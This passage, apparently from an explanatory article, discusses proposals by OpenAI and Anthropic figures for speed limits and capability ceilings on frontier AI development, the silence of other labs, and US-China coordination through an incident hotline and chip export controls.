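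The two approaches could work together. A speed limit alone only delays dangerous models, and labs can rush up to a ceiling if nothing limits their speed. With both, labs would approach each ceiling slowly enough to study the models on the way.

The disagreement over law is more serious. In September, Pachocki had wanted governments or international bodies to help enforce safety bars, but Altman and Brockman's plan didn't rely on them. Anthropic wanted legislation and had told investors that it wouldn't adopt most of Amodei's plan unless the whole industry did. Both companies could sincerely support limits without accepting any if OpenAI waits for an agreement among labs and Anthropic waits for Congress.

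### Other labs and governments

A limit shared by OpenAI and Anthropic alone would leave several strong competitors free to continue. Mowshowitz had called on Google and every other frontier lab to publish their perplexity scores. By 6 December, Faisal and Lorica were describing an exchange between two companies, and neither mentioned an answer from Google, Meta, SpaceX's AI division or a Chinese lab. Some of these labs may have responded, since neither writer was surveying the industry. But no other company's loss curve appears in the accounts of the debate, so outsiders still couldn't tell whether Google's pretraining had sped up as OpenAI's had.

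Those accounts also don't mention any government taking up Pachocki's proposal. The closest official step came earlier, in September, when the White House agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed the agreement in his second essay. The hotline would help each country learn of incidents in the other, but it wouldn't slow AI development in either country.

Amodei wanted the US to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls on chips, and he backed three related bills, MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. The controls would help American labs slow down without losing their lead. They would also give Chinese labs a reason to suspect that the aim was to preserve that lead, and these labs would need to be persuaded otherwise before they accepted a common limit.
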